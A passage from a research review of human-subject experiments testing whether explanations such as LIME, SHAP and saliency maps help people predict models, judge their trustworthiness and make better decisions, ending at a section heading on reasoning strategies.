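Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, compared LIME and SHAP using a model that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. Of the 46 participants, all with experience in machine learning or data science, 24 saw LIME's charts and 22 saw SHAP's. In a trial run, people had relied on their knowledge of things like crime rates instead of reading the charts, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5.

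Participants first studied explanations for three low-price homes, then answered questions about how the features affected the model's output for two new ones. The model was confident about the first new home, while the second was closer to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Correct answers earned two points and wrong answers lost one. The SHAP group's average score fell from 8.18 for the first home to 5.55 for the second. The LIME group's average rose from 5.42 to 6.0, but this change could be due to chance.

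Jalali and colleagues conclude that SHAP's charts are harder to understand near the decision boundary. But they tested only one home at each distance from the boundary, so some other difference between the two homes may have made the charts less useful for the second. Participants also judged their own performance poorly. Of the 20 who said which home was harder, 15 named the first, but none of those 15 had answered the questions about the second correctly.

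Participants next predicted the model's output for two homes it had misclassified. They did this first after seeing an explanation for one home from each price class, and again after seeing explanations for counterfactual and misclassified cases close to the decision boundary.

| Explanations shown | Correct with LIME | Correct with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One home per class | 20 of 48 (42%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
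| Counterfactual and misclassified homes | 31 of 48 (65%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

Guessing among three classes would give 33%, so the first set of explanations helped little, if at all. About three quarters of participants said it did not contain enough information to judge a new home. The extra cases seem to have helped both groups, and afterwards the LIME group scored significantly higher than the SHAP group on the task as a whole (p = .029). But participants answered the same questions about the same two homes both times, and no group repeated the task without the extra cases, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

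LIME's ranges gave people a threshold to apply to a new home, such as "F1 below 0.26". SHAP's users struggled to work out the value at which a feature began to favour a class. LIME's ranges also caused confusion, because two homes in the same price class could have different ranges for F1. SHAP's charts misled some people because the scale changed from one home to the next and the charts showed long bars even when every contribution was small.

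### Saliency maps

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in a photo. For each of 14 test photos, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network to the pixels, because most people in pilot studies preferred its outlines of objects to LIME's patches.

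People who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = .045), a difference of less than one photo in 14. Both groups would have done better by always answering "yes", which would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 test photos, counting false alarms. Participants had some indication of this from the examples, where the network had reported the animal in 9 of every 12.

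Participants expected too few mistakes: they predicted that the network would be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%. Across both groups, they correctly predicted the result for 79% of photos in which the network found a real animal, 47% of its false alarms and 37% of the animals it missed.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network responded to. With maps, 84% of these were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% without maps. Participants without maps mentioned the background and colours more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast, that also affect the output.

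A larger experiment suggests that the benefit depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and tested six attribution methods, including gradient maps and Grad-CAM but not LIME. They criticised Hase and Bansal for showing participants the true labels and for always testing people without explanations first and then with them, since people may improve with practice. Colin and colleagues instead assigned each person to one condition. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions, predicted its output for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice with other images. They could look back at the images they had studied, so they did not have to rely on memory.

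One network distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. Another classified leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows accuracy in the last of the three rounds.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
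| Map unrelated to the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient map | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image significantly improved people's predictions of the model for huskies and wolves. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so for leaves. No method helped with foxes.

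Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which parts of an image affect the network's decision, but not which features of those parts matter. People can easily guess the rule when the map for a wolf highlights snow, but when a map highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the ears' shape, size or colour matters. The researchers tested this idea by automatically measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look. The maps helped less when the regions looked more alike, and the foxes' regions were highly similar. This is a correlation across three datasets, so it supports the idea without proving it.

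They also compared each method's usefulness to people with a common measure of correctness, which is how much the network's score falls when the highlighted pixels are deleted. Methods with more correct maps were not more useful, and may even have been slightly less useful. But the methods also differed in other ways, such as how complicated their maps looked, which could have hidden a benefit of correctness.

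### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Baer and colleagues isolated the effect of correctness by varying it while keeping the appearance of the explanations the same. They showed 200 people curves that an AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes, but there was no AI system. The researchers had built each curve from random fluctuations and added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The added shape took up 15% of the curve. Because its position was random and the fluctuations contained peaks and valleys of similar size, people could hardly tell which one mattered without help.

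A heat map highlighted part of each curve as important for the decision. In the fully correct version, the highlight covered the added peak or valley. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right region. The highlight's position did not depend on the class, so even with a fully correct heat map, participants had to work out the rule from the curve itself. Each participant saw only one level of correctness, with feedback on 20 practice curves and none on 20 test curves.

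| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with fully correct heat maps, accuracy was 14.6 points lower when the heat maps were 70% correct and 16.5 points lower when they were 55% correct. Both differences were significant. At 85%, the estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. This result is inconclusive, so it does not show that people tolerate small errors in an explanation.

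Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. However, people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. At 55%, the spread of scores was also close to the 11 points that guessing on 20 curves would produce.

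A heat map with 70% overlap may have helped so little because a shifted highlight covers one side of a peak and some of the curve next to it, which can look like a slope. Many participants did name a trend or another wrong feature when they described the AI's rule.

Even perfect heat maps helped only some people. Among the 51 participants who saw them, scores clustered either near chance or at a high level, and 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. When the heat maps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. So the errors mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

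Some participants predicted the model well without correctly describing its rule. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heat maps, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned to link certain shapes with a class without being able to put it into words. With perfect heat maps, 12 of the 14 people who named the right pattern scored at least 80%, compared with 8 of 17 when the heat maps were 85% correct. Across the whole experiment, 23 people described only the heat map, not the curve, so they may never have understood what the highlight was for.

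Participants' self-ratings were again a poor guide to their performance. When the heat maps were 55% correct, participants' predictions were hardly better than guesses, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heat maps were 100% correct. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct, and mostly hardly at all otherwise. Users who cannot check whether an explanation is correct therefore cannot rely on feeling that they understand it.

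Every participant saw some kind of heat map, so the experiment cannot show whether the poor ones had no effect or did harm. Baer and colleagues also tested only one kind of error. Errors from LIME or SHAP may be spread over many features and affect people differently.

### Language models in place of participants

To save time and money, some researchers have given the same tests to language models. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a study by Celar and Byrne with seven models. The original participants saw explanations of an app's decisions about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether a chemical was safe. They rated the explanations, predicted further decisions and stated their confidence.

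The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the original study's nine statistical results. All seven models did best on the prediction tasks and worst on confidence. The smaller version of Llama 3 matched people better than the larger one. This was a single study of two similar kinds of explanation, and the original paper may have been in the models' training data.

*ConSim* (2025) introduced a protocol for running such tests on a large scale. A language model, called the simulator, reads a description of a classification task and 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier is wrong about half of the texts.

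In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues reported in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that simulators can get high scores while making little use of the explanations. They repeated the protocol with four simulators and added other kinds of explanation, including LIME's weights. LIME ranked first among ten attribution methods, but its average lead over the others was at most 0.4 percentage points and not significant. Adding LIME's weights to the examples significantly improved the predictions of only one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, and made those of Llama-3.1-8B worse.

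The simulators seem to have classified the texts themselves instead of imitating the classifier. Given only the task description and class names, they still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Always giving the true label would have matched it only 50% of the time, so they must also have shared many of its errors, perhaps because ambiguous texts misled both. On film reviews, they nearly always gave the true sentiment and so matched the classifier only about half the time. Telling them to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

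*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then raise accuracy just by revealing the hidden name. Their dummy explanation, which only linked "Class_0" to the word "surgeon", contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every real concept-based method and raised accuracy by 14 points over no explanation. A LIME list that gives "surgery" a large weight could reveal the hidden name in the same way.

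These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not generate reasoning before answering, so stronger models may give different results. Poché and colleagues recommend that such tests include more of the classifier's errors, add a dummy explanation for comparison, and use tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. The explanations made the clearest difference on a dataset with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

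## Do explanations help people trust the right model and decide better?

People who predict a model's outputs slightly better may still trust a faulty model or follow bad advice. Some experiments therefore ask participants to judge a whole model, for instance whether it is fit for use. Others give participants a model's advice on single cases and count how many cases they decide correctly.

### LIME's first tests with people

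In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME can expose a classifier whose test score is misleading. They trained two classifiers to sort texts into "Christianity" and "atheism", using posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussions. Many words in these posts reveal the group but have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them from the atheism group. One classifier learned from the original posts, and the other from a version with many of these words removed. The researchers then tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

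| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the usual test score would choose the worse classifier. The participants were crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for up to six documents, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people each. The words came from either LIME or the simpler method that removes one word at a time, and the documents were chosen either by submodular pick or at random. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions, and they did best with LIME and submodular pick.

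In a second experiment, crowd workers improved the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it without those words, once for each person, and showed each new classifier to five more people, whose choices produced 50 classifiers. A third round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know these pages existed. Each final classifier drew on the work of three people, who took 3.6 minutes each on average, or just under 11 minutes in total. Together they removed about 200 words when submodular pick chose the documents, compared with 157 when the documents were random.

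For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

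| Students, out of 27 | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 | 25 |

Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations assumed that users recognise an untrustworthy feature on sight. In these experiments people mostly did, but the flaws were easy to recognise. Snow fills whole superpixels, and "Posting" clearly has nothing to do with atheism. Nearly half of the students had thought of the snow before they saw an explanation, probably because both errors suggested it.

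The experiments also lacked some comparisons. No group of students looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. In the first experiment, no group had to choose between the classifiers without explanations or with random words highlighted. The simpler method also worked well there, so LIME's exact weights may have mattered less than seeing a few of the words each classifier used.

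### A placebo test

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, added a placebo to a similar task. They asked 796 crowd workers to compare pairs of models that predict Airbnb prices and choose the one that would be more accurate in use. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles model had the better validation score but did worse when the researchers tested both models on New York listings.

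Each worker made ten choices using bar charts of feature importance. Some charts came from SHAP, and others showed the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, which need no separate explainer. The placebo charts looked the same but showed random numbers. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Source of the chart | 19 numeric features | Eight further features added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
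| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

With the larger set of features, the placebo group, who saw random charts, were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they chose the model with the smaller displayed error on the listing shown. This rule gives the right answer in five of the ten comparisons with the smaller set and six of ten with the larger one, almost exactly what the placebo group scored. SHAP's 69.5% is therefore a gain of about 9 points over the placebo, compared with almost 20 over a coin toss.

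Ridge regression did worse than the placebo on the larger set, so a genuine explanation can leave people worse off than a meaningless one. Varying the number of features in the chart from 1 to 19 made no detectable difference. The experiment did not include LIME.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on snow can look for snow in the explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user has no such suspicion. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos after adding a telltale sign to one class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the sign to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than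 10%.

The researchers then measured how similar these networks' saliency maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. The table shows the results for the text tag and plain gradient maps.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound network's map and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
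| Flawed and sound network's maps for images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps mark the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they mark it nearly as clearly when the network ignores it, and for dogs even more clearly (second row). A user therefore cannot conclude from a highlighted tag that the network is flawed.

The third row concerns a user who happens to inspect only images without the tag. The two networks' maps differ for these images, but a user normally has one network and no sound copy to compare it with. A map also cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

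Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME. LIME should raise fewer false alarms about a tag, because covering a tag that the network ignores does not change the output. It would probably also miss a blurred background, because no single superpixel contains the blur, just as none contains the sepia tone.

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a model before. Only some knew that the classifier might rely on irrelevant signs. They saw a SmoothGrad explanation, a TCAV explanation, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings for the flawed classifier.

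| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had no warning, all three explanations lowered the median from 4 to 3, so they made people more hesitant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues do not count it as rejecting the classifier. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV needs someone to name the suspicious concept in advance, which an unsuspecting user cannot do.

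*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes another way to score explainers when the flaw is unknown, and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown flaws. The scores evaluate the explanations, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference.

### Noticing that a model is unfair

Many people do look for unfairness in a model. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 people a model that recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Each participant saw seven scenarios, including one in which a man and a woman who differed only in sex received different recommendations.

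Each participant saw explanations in one of six layouts. Four list features with signed numbers or bars: LIME's display, two SHAP charts and a table from eli5. The fifth shows Anchors' rules. The sixth, ceteris-paribus profiles, plots how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay the same. Kaufman and colleagues used SHAP's values in every layout that shows weights, so the experiment tests LIME's layout but not its calculations. Higher scores in the table mean that people answered more questions about the model correctly, saw more bias or trusted the model more.

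| Layout | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| eli5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

LIME's layout had the highest comprehension score, even though newcomers in the interviews could not make sense of it. The participants who were scored had a tutorial, and they answered questions about things that LIME's display prints directly, such as the decision and the direction of each feature. With ceteris-paribus profiles, readers have to work out a feature's importance themselves.

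People who understood the unfair model better trusted it slightly less (r = −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to perceived bias. In their statistical model, each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias was associated with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust once they accounted for perceived bias.

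Experiments with 380 more people confirmed parts of this chain. Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one while keeping the display the same raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, which is what a good explanation should achieve. However, keeping the unfair model and changing only the display, so that the bias was less noticeable, also raised trust by 0.20 standard deviations. A lender could therefore gain trust by changing the display without making its model fairer.

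Participants' own interests mattered more than either change. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when people expected the model to give them a loan or thought it would be right to refuse them. The bias was easy to find because "sex" was one of only five features on the screen. It would be harder to find in a model that disadvantages women through their occupation or working hours. Some participants called the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs.

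### Following advice, good and bad

People using a model have to decide case by case whether to follow its advice. If an explanation helps them accept good advice and reject bad advice, a person and a model together could be more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. There, anything that makes people follow the AI more often raises their score, even if they don't learn when it is wrong. Their own study therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. On three datasets, people with the AI's advice did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Explanations made people more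 likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and answered again. Their accuracy rose by somewhere between 2.6 and 11.8 percentage points without explanations, and by somewhere between 0.4 and 7.8 points with feature-based explanations. These ranges overlap widely, so the experiment provides no evidence that the explanations helped.

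Even an exact explanation of a model can lead to worse decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. They predicted the model's output better when it used two features and they could see its weights. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to deal with.

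### Do people read the explanation at all?

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. The 283 participants each judged 15 students from a table of grades, family background and debts. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI predicted 11 of the 15 correctly. One group saw no explanation. The other groups saw each feature's importance as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or text.

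People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, but they would have done about as well by copying the AI every time (73.3%). When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% of cases where it was wrong, so they could only partly tell good advice from bad.

The bar charts and texts made people more willing to switch, while the highlights had no significant effect. Spillner and colleagues write that people were 6.5 times as likely to switch with a text as without an explanation, but 6.5 is an odds ratio. If someone would otherwise switch in 36% of cases, odds 6.5 times as high would mean switching in about 79%, a little over twice as often. The estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from about 2 to 22.

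Texts persuaded participants without experience of AI to switch almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of the time) as when it was right (77%). Those with experience switched 37% and 51% of the time, respectively. These comparisons are descriptive because the researchers did not test them separately.

In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw it, 87% did not follow the instruction. The researchers later concluded that they had hidden it too well. The AI had also agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so people had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, participants spent about half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them. An explanation therefore has little chance of correcting a mistake that the person and the AI share.

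### Two studies of fraud analysts

Most of these experiments used crowd workers and invented tasks. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) instead tested three professional analysts who check card payments for an online merchant. The analysts reviewed real transactions with the data alone, with the merchant's fraud-model score added, or with both the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models. The researchers found that explanations significantly improved accuracy.

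Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with the same analysts and merchant but made it more like the analysts' daily work (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*).

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, as in real work |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
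| Measure of success | Accuracy and similar rates | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features; irrelevant features |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the money lost through wrong decisions divided by the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. Unlike accuracy, it gives more weight to errors that lose more money. Suppose a genuine customer spends $100. The researchers assume that this customer will spend another $300 in the long run, so approving the purchase is worth $400. If an analyst blocks it, the merchant loses the sale half of the time and the customer one time in ten, for an average loss of $80. Approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 costs $300, because the merchant loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud.

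| Condition | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

The model's score made analysts 28 seconds faster, mostly because they passed fewer transactions to a senior analyst, each of which the researchers counted as ten extra minutes. Explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness over the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down by 16 and 14 seconds. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest losses in the table, but neither difference was significant.

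The analysts felt that the explanations helped, although they did not make better decisions with them. They said they were sure of their decision more often than with the score alone, by over 10 percentage points, and they rated the available information more highly. Random and irrelevant features did not have this effect, so the analysts could tell that the real explanations were more sensible.

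Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that small choices in an experiment's design can reverse its result. But they changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered. The new measure cannot fully account for the different result, because explanations did not significantly improve plain accuracy in the second study either.

The second study is not conclusive. Only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, so each condition contained about 75 fraud cases, too few to detect moderate differences in how many the analysts caught. The analysts also completed the conditions in a fixed order, with the placebos last, so practice may have affected the comparison.

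*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used simulated analysts in the same setting and suggests why LIME might be less useful there. LIME's lists repeated the same features across transactions more often than the other two methods' lists did. A feature that ranks high for nearly every transaction does little to help distinguish fraudulent transactions from legitimate ones.

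### Where visual explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested explanations with experts doing their own work. Factory workers inspected electronic products for defects, and radiologists examined chest X-rays. In both professions, those who saw the AI's assessment with a heat map of the regions behind it did better than those who saw only the assessment.

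The researchers repeated the factory task with non-experts. Again, those who saw heat maps identified defective products more precisely than those who saw only the AI's assessment. They took no longer, at 4.5 seconds per image compared with 4.6 for the other group.

These results deserve weight because the comparison group had the same AI without explanations. A 2018 trial that Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss had no such group. In that trial, five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery much better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without either. The predictions alone might have had the same effect.

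Heat maps may suit inspection particularly well because workers can check what they highlight. If a map marks a corner of a circuit board, the worker can look there for a defect. The fraud analysts could not check a highlighted feature this way, because knowing that a billing address raised the score did not tell them whether the payment was fraudulent. This account fits the results, but the experiments did not test it.

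Saliency maps do not always help, either. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with these heat maps, concludes that results depended strongly on how accurate the AI was and surprisingly little on factors such as the kind of explanation.

### How much could an explanation add?

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, it may have been useless, or people may not have used it well. There may also have been nothing left to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of any information v. The ideal decision-maker's average payoff is

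R(v) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | v ] ]

Here s is the true state of the world, a is the action and u(a, s) is the payoff. For each possible v, the ideal decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

Their example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Without any information about the patient, a biopsy is worth 0.4 on average, so the best policy is to skip it every time, which earns 0.5. If the X-ray showed perfectly who is ill, the ideal decision-maker would order biopsies only for those patients and earn an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

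Guo and colleagues define three quantities, with invented numbers here for the doctors:

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | Best payoff with the X-ray, minus best payoff without information | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Complementary value | Best payoff with the X-ray, minus best payoff from knowing only what doctors decided | 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08 |
| Behavioural value | Doctors' payoff with explanations, minus their payoff without | 0.61 − 0.60 = 0.01 |

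The first two rows do not include the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It can only help people who overlook something in the input. The first two quantities therefore show how much any explanation could help, and researchers can estimate them before showing anyone an explanation.

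Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They also applied it to the part of an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | LIME heat map | +10 | 7 to 13 |
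| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heat map | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | all within −1 to +2 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | all within −3 to +1 |

People are bad at spotting fake reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the useful information in the text, which left a lot of room for improvement. For book and beer reviews, most of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result before the experiment.

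The random heat maps highlighted words without regard to the model, yet they produced most of the improvement that LIME did. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely or follow the AI more readily. Either way, the content of LIME's weights may account for only about 3 points of the 10-point improvement, and even that is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

Guo and colleagues also reject Fok and Weld's 2024 proposal that explanations help only if they let people verify the AI's answer. An explanation may instead direct people to information they already have or warn them that the model is unreliable. The inspection studies fit the proposal but do not show that verification is the only way explanations can help.

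### The average effect

Meta-analyses combine many experiments into one estimate. Because the experiments use different scores, meta-analyses convert each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points within a group, a g of 0.1 means the groups' averages differ by one percentage point.

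*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. About half of the results came from conditions with explanations, but according to Guo and colleagues, the explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

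*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) isolates the effect of the explanation. It combines 33 studies from 27 papers in which people chose between options and different groups received different kinds of help. It excludes designs like that of the fraud studies, where the same analysts worked under every condition, and experiments in which people predicted the model's output.

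| Advice with explanations, compared with… | g | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| no help | 0.52 | 95% interval 0.28 to 0.76 |
| advice alone, all studies | 0.09 | 95% interval 0.01 to 0.16 |
| advice alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | Not significant (p = .38) |
| advice alone, some concerns | 0.11 | p = .02 |
| advice alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | p < .01 |

As the first row shows, most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice, so a study can report that explainable AI works well even when the explanations contribute little. The effect of explanations by themselves is g = 0.09, which means a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time.

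Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was largest in the studies with the weakest methods, such as unclear assignment to groups. Without the four high-risk studies, the estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Results also varied around the average, mostly because of a few unusual ones that Haag thinks reflect differences in context.

Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so changing the type of explanation alone does not seem to solve the problem.

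People may also need practice before they can use an explanation well, and experiments rarely provide it. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), only 98 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from conditions in which participants learned whether their decisions were right. None of the experiments compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that feedback was an important difference between the experiment and their real work, where they keep learning from the results of their decisions.

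## How do people reason from weights to beliefs about the model?

A low score on a prediction test shows that people misjudged the model, but not which step of their reasoning went wrong. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to describe people's reasoning steps precisely enough for a computer to carry them out. They listened to people reasoning aloud about charts of feature weights, turned the reasoning into formulas, and compared the formulas with the answers of several hundred other people.

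### Four strategies

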